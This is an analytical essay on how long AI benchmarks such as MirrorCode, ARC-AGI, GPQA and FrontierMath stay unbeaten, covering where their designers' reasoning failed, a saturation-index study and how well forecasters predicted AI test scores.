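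Adamczewski expected the benchmark to be very hard for AI. But he said on Epoch AI's podcast that spring that models had already saturated many of the tasks from early in the project, before its release. The hardest one they could definitely complete was CommonMark, a precise set of rules for turning simply formatted text into web pages. Its reference program has about 16,000 lines of C. Models made progress on the largest programs but did not finish them with up to a billion tokens. He guessed that more tokens would be enough, though he was very unsure.

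Epoch AI released MirrorCode in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, solving only simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

The best-known result is for gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and missed one about editing dates, which counts as a failure because the benchmark requires passing every test. Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect. The rule is harsher for larger programs, which have more obscure commands to get wrong.

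By August, models were rebuilding even larger programs on a similar test called ProgramBench. Claude Opus 5 fully rebuilt nine programs, including the database sqlite and the video tool ffmpeg, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026*. That was more than four times the previous best, which must therefore have been two at most.

Adamczewski can keep adding larger programs, but testing models on them gets expensive. One run on a large MirrorCode task took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's regular leaderboard, which leaves out the small programs, requires 90 runs per model. If every run cost $2,600, scoring one model would cost $234,000. The leaderboard also stops each run after seven days or 10 billion tokens, so a model may fail a large program because it ran out of time or tokens.

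Size is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Most of the programs are open source, and models have probably seen their code in training, which could make a famous large program easier than an obscure small one. Epoch AI screened for memorised code. Models solved several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed some that did, but memorisation may still have raised the scores.

### Why an exact target helps

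The calculation at the start of this section assumed that a model never corrects its mistakes. In MirrorCode, a model can correct most of them because it can always find out the correct output.

One example is dirname, a small tool that prints the folder part of a file's address. For "/home/ana/notes.txt" it prints "/home/ana". A model might write a version that deletes the last slash and everything after it, which gives the right answer here. If the model then tries "/home/ana/" on both programs, the original prints "/home" and the new version prints "/home/ana". This mismatch shows that the rule is wrong and gives the model an example to work from. If the documentation doesn't cover an odd case, such as an address with no slash, the model can run the original to check what it prints.

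A model that corrects even some of its mistakes is much more likely to finish a long task. With 99.9% accuracy per step, a model that finds and fixes 90% of its mistakes has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps, compared with one in 22,000 if it fixes none. If it fixes 99% of them, its chance is 90%. In general, fixing nine mistakes out of ten lets a model attempt a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

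MirrorCode's harness also lets a model run the visible tests at any time, and the results show how much work remains. Adamczewski thinks this is why models can keep working through many times more text than fits in their context window. Earlier work is summarised through compaction, and if a summary leaves something out, a failing test can reveal the problem.

Fixing one part of a program can break another. Adamczewski mentions an experiment in which Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. His impression was that Nicholas Carlini, who ran the experiment at Anthropic, stopped when progress seemed to stall and attempts to make the compiled programs run faster were introducing bugs.

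The feature that helps a model correct itself also makes it easy to train models on this kind of task. A developer can take an existing command-line program, hide the source code and mark a model's attempts automatically. *ProgramGym* (2026) describes a way to produce many such training environments. Future scores may therefore reflect training in rebuilding programs as well as general programming ability.

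Most jobs don't come with a finished copy of the result to check against. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. This may be partly because the goals were vaguer than MirrorCode's, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Who wins depends on the hours

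Anthropic published its old hiring test with results for different models and amounts of computing. Lower cycle counts are better.

| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours in the harness | 1,548 |
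| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

The best person working for two hours got about 1,790 cycles, so Opus 4.5 was clearly ahead at that limit. Another nine and a half hours reduced its count by only 6%, while people gained more from extra time. Hume reports that the fastest human solution ever submitted was substantially better than anything Claude had produced, though he doesn't give its cycle count. Some of the strongest applicants who ignored the time limit built small compilers to optimise the program for them, which would hardly be worthwhile with only two hours. They may also have had help from AI, since the rules allowed it.

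The models make better use of long runs on MirrorCode than on the hiring test, probably in large part because of the goal. When a model rebuilds gotree, any failing test shows that the work isn't finished. In the hiring test, nothing shows how fast the program could be, which is why Opus 4.5 stopped early and why a single number from Hume was enough to make it resume work.

Nobody has timed people on MirrorCode, so it is uncertain how far ahead of them models are. Epoch AI believes that gotree would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks, which at 40 hours a week would make Opus 4.7 six to 49 times as fast. For the hardest programs, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates weeks to months. Measuring a human baseline would mean paying several engineers for that long on every program, and larger programs would cost even more. METR, which also estimates models' time horizons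 (the length of task they can complete), has had trouble with measurement more generally. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

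## How long the tests lasted, and where their designers' reasoning failed or held

The table lists the tests in order of publication, with the unbeaten ones at the end. How long a test lasted depends on what counts as beating it, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Test | Published | Theory of difficulty | Criterion | Lifetime | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted-text CAPTCHA | 2000 | Reading distorted words is an unsolved AI problem | 80% on Yahoo's version | 2 years (up to 14 for 99% accuracy) | Image-recognition program |
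| Arimaa | 2002 | Too many moves to search, so play needs human-like judgement | Program wins the official Challenge | 12.5 years | Search guided by patterns from human games |
| Havannah bet | 2002 | Programs can't judge a position | Program wins one game in ten | 10 years | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | Resolving the pronouns takes common sense | 90% on published sentences | 8 years | Fine-tuned language model |
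| HellaSwag | 2019 | Wrong endings chosen to fool a language model | 95%, about the human score | Just under 4 years | Language model |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | Common sense, with telltale patterns filtered out | 90% | 19 months | Fine-tuned language model |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Every puzzle has a new rule, so preparation helps little | 85% | 5 years | Reasoning model |
| GPQA | 2023 | Needs expert reasoning and can't be looked up | Beats experts with PhDs | 10 months (2 years to saturation) | Reasoning model |
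| Anthropic's hiring test, first version | About 2024 | AI has trouble with long problems | Beats almost all applicants in four hours | Just over a year | Language model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Rules that combine or depend on context | 85% | Under 15 months (20 for open-source programs) | Reasoning model |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Needs research-level reasoning | Saturation | 14 months | Reasoning model |
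| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Machines need more actions than people to learn a new game | Human action efficiency | 5 months with the provider's harness | Reasoning model |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Needs obscure expert knowledge | Saturation | Standing in June 2026, at 59% | – |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | January 2026 | Nobody has solved the problems | All solved | Standing, with a few solved | – |
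| Anthropic's hiring test, puzzle version | By January 2026 | The puzzles are unlike anything in the training data | Beats the best people | Standing against Claude Opus 4.5 | – |
| MirrorCode | June 2026 | The programs are very large | All programs rebuilt | Standing at release, at 56% | – |
| TuringSpace | November 2026 | Needs spatial reasoning | The human score of 94% | Standing, at 74% | – |

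The beaten tests published since 2023 lasted between five and 15 months, while most of those from before 2012 lasted at least eight years. Part of the drop is due to how recent the newer tests are. By early December 2026, a test published in March 2025 could have lasted at most 20 months, so any test from that year that will last a long time is still unbeaten.

Short lifetimes aren't new either. *Plotting Progress in AI* (Kiela, Thrush and colleagues at Contextual AI, 2023) reports that models saturated GLUE, a set of language tasks, within a year, and saturated SuperGLUE, a replacement meant to last longer, even faster. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) says models took up to eighteen months to outscore people on SuperGLUE.

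Counting from publication also omits the time spent building a test. Models had saturated many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that models could saturate an entire benchmark before its designers finish it.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

The cases in the table are too few and too different to show which features make a test last. Akhtar and colleagues looked for such features in 60 text-only benchmarks, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. They recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, known flaws and top five model scores. They left out benchmarks without reasonably current scores, so the sample provides little evidence about tests that nobody attempts.

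Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth model, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. If the gap is twice its standard error, S is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues count saturation as high when S is at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

One of their examples is MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 fifth with 98.2%. To calculate the standard error, they use the usual formula but replace the number of questions with its square root, here about 22.4:

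√((0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4) ≈ 0.034

The gap is 0.010, so R is about 0.30 and S is 0.92, which they call very high saturation.

The square root is meant to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it makes the standard error for MATH-500 nearly five times as large. With all 500 questions in the formula, R would be 1.4 and S would be 0.14, which falls in the "low" category. That label would be misleading, because a gap of 1.4 standard errors is still below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

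Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on the index's settings. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

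When the features were analyzed together, older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test private made no reliable difference, and neither did asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. These findings differ a lot in strength.

Saturation was only weakly related to age. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend across age groups was not statistically significant.

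The effect of size is partly built into the formula. If the first and fifth models kept their scores but the test had 50,000 questions instead of 500, S would fall from 0.92 to 0.42. A larger test measures small differences more precisely, which is useful for comparing models, but that doesn't mean machines take longer to master it.

The finding on secrecy rests on four private benchmarks. If two of them were saturated, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate would run from 7% to 93%. Secrecy could therefore help a great deal or not at all. The comparison of answer formats is more reliable, with 31 open-ended and 28 closed benchmarks of similar age, but it could still easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points.

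Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. They cited ARC-AGI as an example that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. By November 2026, however, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on the second version of ARC-AGI.

### Indistinguishable is not the same as solved

The index measures whether a test can distinguish the leading models, not whether they have solved the task. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this and call it stagnation. The same formula gives GPQA Diamond an index of at least 0.8 based on top-five scores between 83% and 88%, but a later model reached 94%.

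Other definitions of saturation give very different totals. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model scores 80%, which includes nearly all the pre-2025 benchmarks it examined. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%. Either threshold would count LiveBench, at 79%, as unsaturated. But either would count a test as saturated if one model scored 95% and the rest scored 60%, even though that test still separates the best model from its rivals.

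When models' scores converge near the ceiling of a valid test, the models may have mastered the task. According to Akhtar and colleagues, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) shows that models' results become much less sensitive to minor changes in a test as it saturates. This is some evidence that high scores reflect real skill, although it can't show that the test measures the ability its designer had in mind.

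### Five errors in the designers' reasoning

The errors fall into five groups, and some designers made more than one.

**Some designers mistook the limits of one method for the limits of all machines.** Freeling knew that programs could not play Havannah well by using a formula to judge positions, but Monte Carlo tree search needs no such formula. Levesque and colleagues thought that a huge collection of text would be little help with Winograd schemas. That was true of programs that counted which words appear together, but not of language models trained on the text. A designer could avoid this error completely only by ruling out methods that nobody has invented yet.

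**Some designers assumed that machines would need the same abilities as people.** People use common sense to interpret the pronouns in Winograd schemas and judgement to play Arimaa, but an ability can be enough to solve a task without being necessary. RoBERTa succeeded on the schemas and Sharp at Arimaa with much less of these abilities than expected. Models also solved some FrontierMath problems through numerical shortcuts that the problem writers hadn't intended.

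**Reading today's failures as lasting.** In spring 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described ARC Prize's study of two models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The study did not predict how later models would do, but a reader could easily have taken the errors for permanent weaknesses. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with its provider's harness. Epoch AI did make a prediction, suggesting that some Tier 4 problems might stay unsolved for decades. Hume relied on AI's difficulty with long problems, but in his hiring test that difficulty lasted little more than a year.

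**Judging difficulty by what people find hard.** Hume based one replacement test on an optimisation that he had found hard, but so had many other engineers, and the training data covered it well as a result. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam require knowledge that takes a person years to acquire in a single field, but a model can learn from texts in every field at once. Human difficulty is still sometimes a useful guide. On FrontierMath, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5.4 Pro both did worse on Tier 4 than on the easier tiers.

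Designers can mistake the limits of their test setup for the model's, and the error is hard to notice because they expect low scores. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, which limited memory. When ARC Prize switched Astra to the provider's harness, the runs took less than a third of the time, and Astra used about half as many tokens on the games it solved with both harnesses. Faisal reports that the winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 contest addressed the same problem by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. Wrong answer keys had a similar effect on FrontierMath, where they lowered the scores of models that had solved problems correctly.

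The first four errors made designers too confident that their tests would stay hard. The fifth also made the tests look harder than they were, so it could hide the other errors until somebody fixed the setup.

### What the designers got right

Several designers never claimed that their tests would last. Von Ahn and colleagues expected researchers to solve most CAPTCHA problems eventually, and Syed allowed for advances in AI when he estimated that Arimaa would hold until 2020. The nearly correct forecast in Humanity's Last Exam deserves more credit than a general expectation that a test will be beaten, because it gave a score and a date that could have been badly wrong.

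Some designers also wanted people to try to beat their tests, and ARC-AGI has succeeded by that standard. ARC Prize (2025) reported 1,455 teams and 90 research papers for the 2025 contest, up from 47 papers the year before. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams entered the two 2026 contests and researchers submitted 708 papers. The winning programs are open source, so other researchers can build on them. Arimaa's prize attracted far fewer programmers and led to a better version of an existing method rather than the new one Syed had hoped for.

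Other designers correctly identified what machines lacked. Chollet thought it was the ability to adapt to each puzzle, and scores on his ARC-AGI-1 rose only when systems began to do this. He also held that the puzzles required very little stored knowledge. Consistent with this, a small network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. The best entry in the previous year's contest scored 24%, though possibly on different puzzles.

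Syed and Freeling were right that the programs of 2002 judged positions poorly, but wrong about how long this weakness would keep human players ahead.

Correctly identifying what machines lack can even shorten a test's life, because developers then know what to work on. ARC Prize publicised the missing ability and offered money to anyone who could build a system that had it. Its staff accept that their tests will need replacing, and wrote after Astra's result that "as frontier AI capabilities advance, our benchmarks must advance with them."

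This defence can make the general theory impossible to refute, because a designer who replaces each beaten test with a harder one can always say that the new one captures what machines still lack. ARC Prize partly avoided this problem by stating a specific hypothesis about action efficiency and admitting that it had been wrong about leading models.

### Worse theories or faster progress?

Esposito and Zhang offer a simple model of how a test wears out. The value of a question for telling leading models apart is

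φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't show which models are better. The number z measures, from 0 to 1, how far contamination or targeted training has spoiled the question. At z = 0.8, a question of ideal difficulty is a fifth as useful as it would be unspoiled. As models improve, easy questions stop being useful first, and hard ones eventually follow.

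How long a test lasts depends on how far its hardest questions are beyond current models and how quickly models improve. Suppose ability rises by 10 points a year on some scale. A test whose hardest questions are 50 points out of reach lasts five years, as ARC-AGI-1 did. If another test lasts only 15 months, models may have improved four times as fast, or its hardest questions may have been only 12.5 points out of reach, and the lifetime alone isn't enough to tell which.

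Scores on a single test can help, because its questions stay the same while models change. On ARC-AGI-1, language models without reasoning went from 0% to about 5% in four years, then o3 reached 87.5% before the end of 2024. The *Robustness* paper reproduces a chart from the International AI Safety Report showing that accuracy on PhD-level science questions rose from 33% to 70% within 15 months. Contamination or better elicitation may explain part of such a rise, but a change in the designers' theories can't explain it.

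The designers' theories don't seem to have become worse. Syed misjudged what it would take to win at Arimaa, yet the game lasted more than twelve years, while the first version of Chollet's puzzles lasted five even though he was largely right about what they required. Designers have also become more careful about checking their claims. Rein and colleagues gave GPQA to skilled outsiders with web access, and ARC Prize tested its games on hundreds of people.

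The way people attack the tests has also changed. Somebody had to spend years building Sharp, which could play only Arimaa. A general-purpose model can attempt dozens of tests as soon as its developer finishes training it, so a new test is much less likely to last simply because nobody has worked on it. One advance can also defeat several tests at once. Reasoning models beat tests of science, mathematics and abstract puzzles whose designers had given quite different reasons for their difficulty. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* argues that tests made of short, text-only questions that are easy to mark and on which experts do better than machines are now obsolete. These failures are more likely to have a common cause than to come from a separate mistake by each designer.

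Faster progress and wider effort therefore probably explain most of the drop in lifetimes. But some newer tests were also closer to what AI could already do when they were released. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first version, so teams could start from methods they had already developed. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that the models of 2024 got wrong, but it couldn't distinguish questions slightly beyond those models from questions far beyond them.

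Expectations of how long a test will last have also fallen. Syed had hoped Arimaa would last nearly two decades. One of Epoch AI's podcast hosts says in *Are AI benchmarks doomed* that FrontierMath's designers worked hard to make it last, and he describes the one or two years before it neared saturation as already relatively good.

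## What the record says about forecasting AI

Designers have an incentive to believe that their tests are hard, so their predictions may be a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast AI. Since 2021, people with less at stake have answered similar questions in several contests. Most of these contests collect probabilities, which show how confident people were as well as what they expected.

### Contests on test scores

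In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting website Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, which contains problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two cover recognising actions in videos and recognising images altered slightly to fool the program.

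| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Prizes averaged about $80 per person for each test, and the website limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But better pay and a better website didn't help much. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and they gave only about a one in four chance that a model would score above 50% on MATH by 2026.

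A model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50% on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores turned out to be 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results were well within the predicted range. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt had also listed likely sources of improvement in advance. Most of them contributed, but the list did not include larger models being trained on more data.

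The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in the subjects covered or superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

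| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more. The experts may have done better only because they heard about Minerva sooner, since it appeared around the time the first forecasts were due. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so the forecasting errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

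The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow changes. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

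There is some evidence that forecasters made the opposite error before 2021 and expected AI to progress faster than it did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. It also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs of this error. Forecasters therefore can't assume a constant bias and correct for it by raising every estimate.

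### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

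An early success doesn't show that the experts' 60% figure for 2040 was wrong. But spread evenly over 15 years, that chance would be 4% a year, so they probably thought such an early success was unlikely.

The median also doesn't show how widely forecasters disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

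In another survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the best AI model's METR time horizon at the end of 2026. The survey used the 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

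METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)). Most of the increase that experts had expected over eight months came in less than three weeks. Some of that speed may reflect a delay in measuring the model, but the forecasts still implied little further progress that year.

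Survey respondents also predicted when the time horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts in 2022, but here they expected faster progress. The record doesn't support always preferring one group's forecasts to the other's.

### How long might the next test last?

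A forecast can also start from how long earlier tests lasted. Of the ten tests in the previous section's table that date from 2023 or later, five have been beaten and the other five had not been as of their last reported results.

A test that is still standing should count as having survived only until the last serious attempt on it. By that measure, Humanity's Last Exam has lasted 17 months and FrontierMath: Open Problems about eight. The other three, MirrorCode, TuringSpace and Anthropic's puzzle version, have results only from around their release, so they add almost no information.

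The Kaplan–Meier method estimates how long tests last, using both finished and unfinished lifetimes. Each time a test falls, we count the tests observed up to that age and multiply the running survival estimate by the share that survived. We entered "just over a year" for Anthropic's first hiring test as 13 months.

| Age in months | Tests observed to that age | Test beaten | Estimated share surviving |
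|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | ARC-AGI-3 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 10 | 5 | GPQA | 86% × 4/5 = 69% |
| 13 | 4 | First hiring test | 69% × 3/4 = 51% |
| 14 | 3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 51% × 2/3 = 34% |
| 15 | 2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 34% × 1/2 = 17% |

The number observed falls by two after the first row because ARC-AGI-3 has been beaten and Open Problems has no results beyond eight months. The estimated median lifetime is 14 months. If we had left out the tests that had not yet been beaten, we would have concluded that no test lasts longer than 15 months, although Humanity's Last Exam had already lasted 17.

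The median is more robust than the other figures in the table. Suppose we count GPQA as beaten only when it saturated, after two years, and ARC-AGI-3 as unbeaten because no model has met its criterion with the standard harness. The median then rises only to 15 months, but the estimated chance of lasting a year rises from 69% to 100%. Even without these changes, the standard error on the 69% is about 19 percentage points.

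The seven older tests, published between 2000 and 2019, had a median lifetime of five years. The median for all 17 tests is two years, which describes neither the older nor the newer tests well. The older group also leaves out neglected tests such as Octi, and only programs built for one task attempted its early tests.

Another problem is that the method treats tests as if they fell independently. ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 all fell between June and September 2026, at very different ages. New models probably mattered much more than the tests' ages. A forecaster would therefore do better to estimate when models will next improve greatly than to assume that each new test will last about 14 months.

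### Why scores near zero mislead

A model's ability can improve steadily while its score on a hard test barely moves. This is easier to see in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1−p)) for a model that answers a share p of questions correctly. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.9 and 0.5% has −5.3.

In a common statistical model of tests, a system's log-odds of answering a question correctly equal its ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose the questions on a test start five units above a system's ability, and ability then rises by one unit a month. The monthly scores are 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The score gains four percentage points in the first two months and 46 in the last two, although ability rises at a constant rate.

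OpenAI's models followed a similar path on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

| Model | Month | Score | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% | −6.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | −5.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The three middle models are almost evenly spaced in log-odds. Extending the percentages for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a straight line would have given a prediction of about 15% for the next model, while extending their log-odds would have given 62%, almost exactly the actual result.

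That success is easy to find in hindsight. The steps before and after the middle three are much smaller, so the full series isn't a straight line. Anthropic's models don't form one either, with log-odds of −5.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, −6.3 for Opus 4.7, −0.8 for Opus 5 and 1.5 for Fable 5.2.

The test conditions seem to have been similar, though there may have been small changes between runs. ARC Prize used its standard harness for GPT-5.5 and names it again for GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, while OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to the official harness. The reasoning setting also matters. Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort, which would make its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol 30.8 percentage points instead of 54.9.

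ARC-AGI-3 scores squared action efficiency instead of the share of questions answered correctly, so the usual interpretation of log-odds doesn't strictly apply. The example shows that a score can look flat before a steep rise, but it doesn't give a general rule for predicting the next model's score.

Progress can also speed up on the log-odds scale. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, which has no finite log-odds, but if its true success rate was 0.1%, models gained about four units of log-odds in the four years to GPT-4o and another four with o3 later in 2024. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's response that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

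### One scale from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale so that a trend can continue after each of them saturates. It uses a curve of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Software finds the values that best fit all the available scores together. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap.

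This invented example has two tests, both with α = 1.

| Capability | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The first and last models are hard to compare on either test alone, because the weaker one scores near the bottom of the hard test and the stronger one scores near the top of the easy test. Testers can use the two models in between to work out how much harder one test is than the other. They can then retire the easy test and still place new models on the same scale.

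The scale's accuracy depends on the scores used to build it. A curve that rises to 100% will underestimate strong models on a test such as Humanity's Last Exam, where errors in the answer key keep the highest achievable score well below 100%. The choice of harness can matter even more. On ARC-AGI-3, switching GPT-6 Astra from the standard harness to its provider's raised its log-odds from 0.5 to 6.9, a larger gain than the one from GPT-5.5 to Astra on the standard harness.

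A single number also hides differences between abilities. If one model is better at mathematics and another at interpreting images, their ranking depends on how many tests of each kind the index includes. The index remains useful after models master individual tests only if people keep adding harder ones. Readers also can't tell from a ten-point gain which jobs a model can now do.

### Inferring too much from a high score

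Forecasters can also expect too much to change once AI does well on a hard test. On a podcast by Epoch AI, Tom Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than followed. He was referring to when models scored about 50%. He called his earlier view naive, but he also suspects a lasting problem, because it may be very hard to capture the complexity of long real-world tasks in a benchmark.

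His example somewhat exaggerates the gap. With four options per question, a model that can answer a third of the questions and picks at random on the rest scores 50% on average, which is far from solving the test.

Greg Burnham replied that people had expected too much from benchmarks. A high GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained science questions like those on the test, but the test was not designed to measure how much this would help a working scientist. He also argued that AI's effects had been large, citing the enormous investment in it and its growing revenue. In his view, people who took the scores as a sign of something important may have been broadly right, even if they misjudged what would happen and how soon.

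Their exchange about GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, shows where the inference can fail. Adamczewski said OpenAI had presented it as something like an early indicator of automation, yet productivity statistics didn't seem to reflect the high scores. Burnham said each task comes with the necessary documents and usually ends with a single written output, while real jobs are much less tidy. His colleague Florian Brand compared the tasks to fixing a bug. He said models have changed how software engineers work by taking over such tasks, but haven't replaced the engineers.

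The Remote Labor Index uses paid projects from the freelance website Upwork, many of which call for images or other media. Human graders judge whether the customer would probably have accepted the model's work. When Burnham spoke in spring 2026, GDPval was nearly saturated, but models were still far from succeeding on the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster who looked only at GDPval would have had a very incomplete picture of how well models could do paid work.

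Economic forecasts can also be too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. One forecaster who later reviewed their own answers had expected annualized AI revenue to reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, but the survey's organisers put it at about $30.5 billion. They had also expected the public to pay more attention to AI than it did. A test score doesn't predict revenue, public attention and productivity equally well.

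### What "no machine can do this yet" supports

If skilled people have recently tried hard to get the best available models to do a task and failed, those models probably can't do it reliably under those conditions. The failure is much weaker evidence about models released a year later, especially if few people tried or the test harness lacked something the model needed.

A forecast needs several scores from successive models on the same questions, with the same harness and similar effort. Easier versions of the task also help, because success on them can reveal progress while the score on the full task is still zero. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't improve on the trend, so the trend is a reasonable starting point. The forecast's range should be wide enough to include a jump like Minerva's or o3's, which earlier scores gave little sign of.

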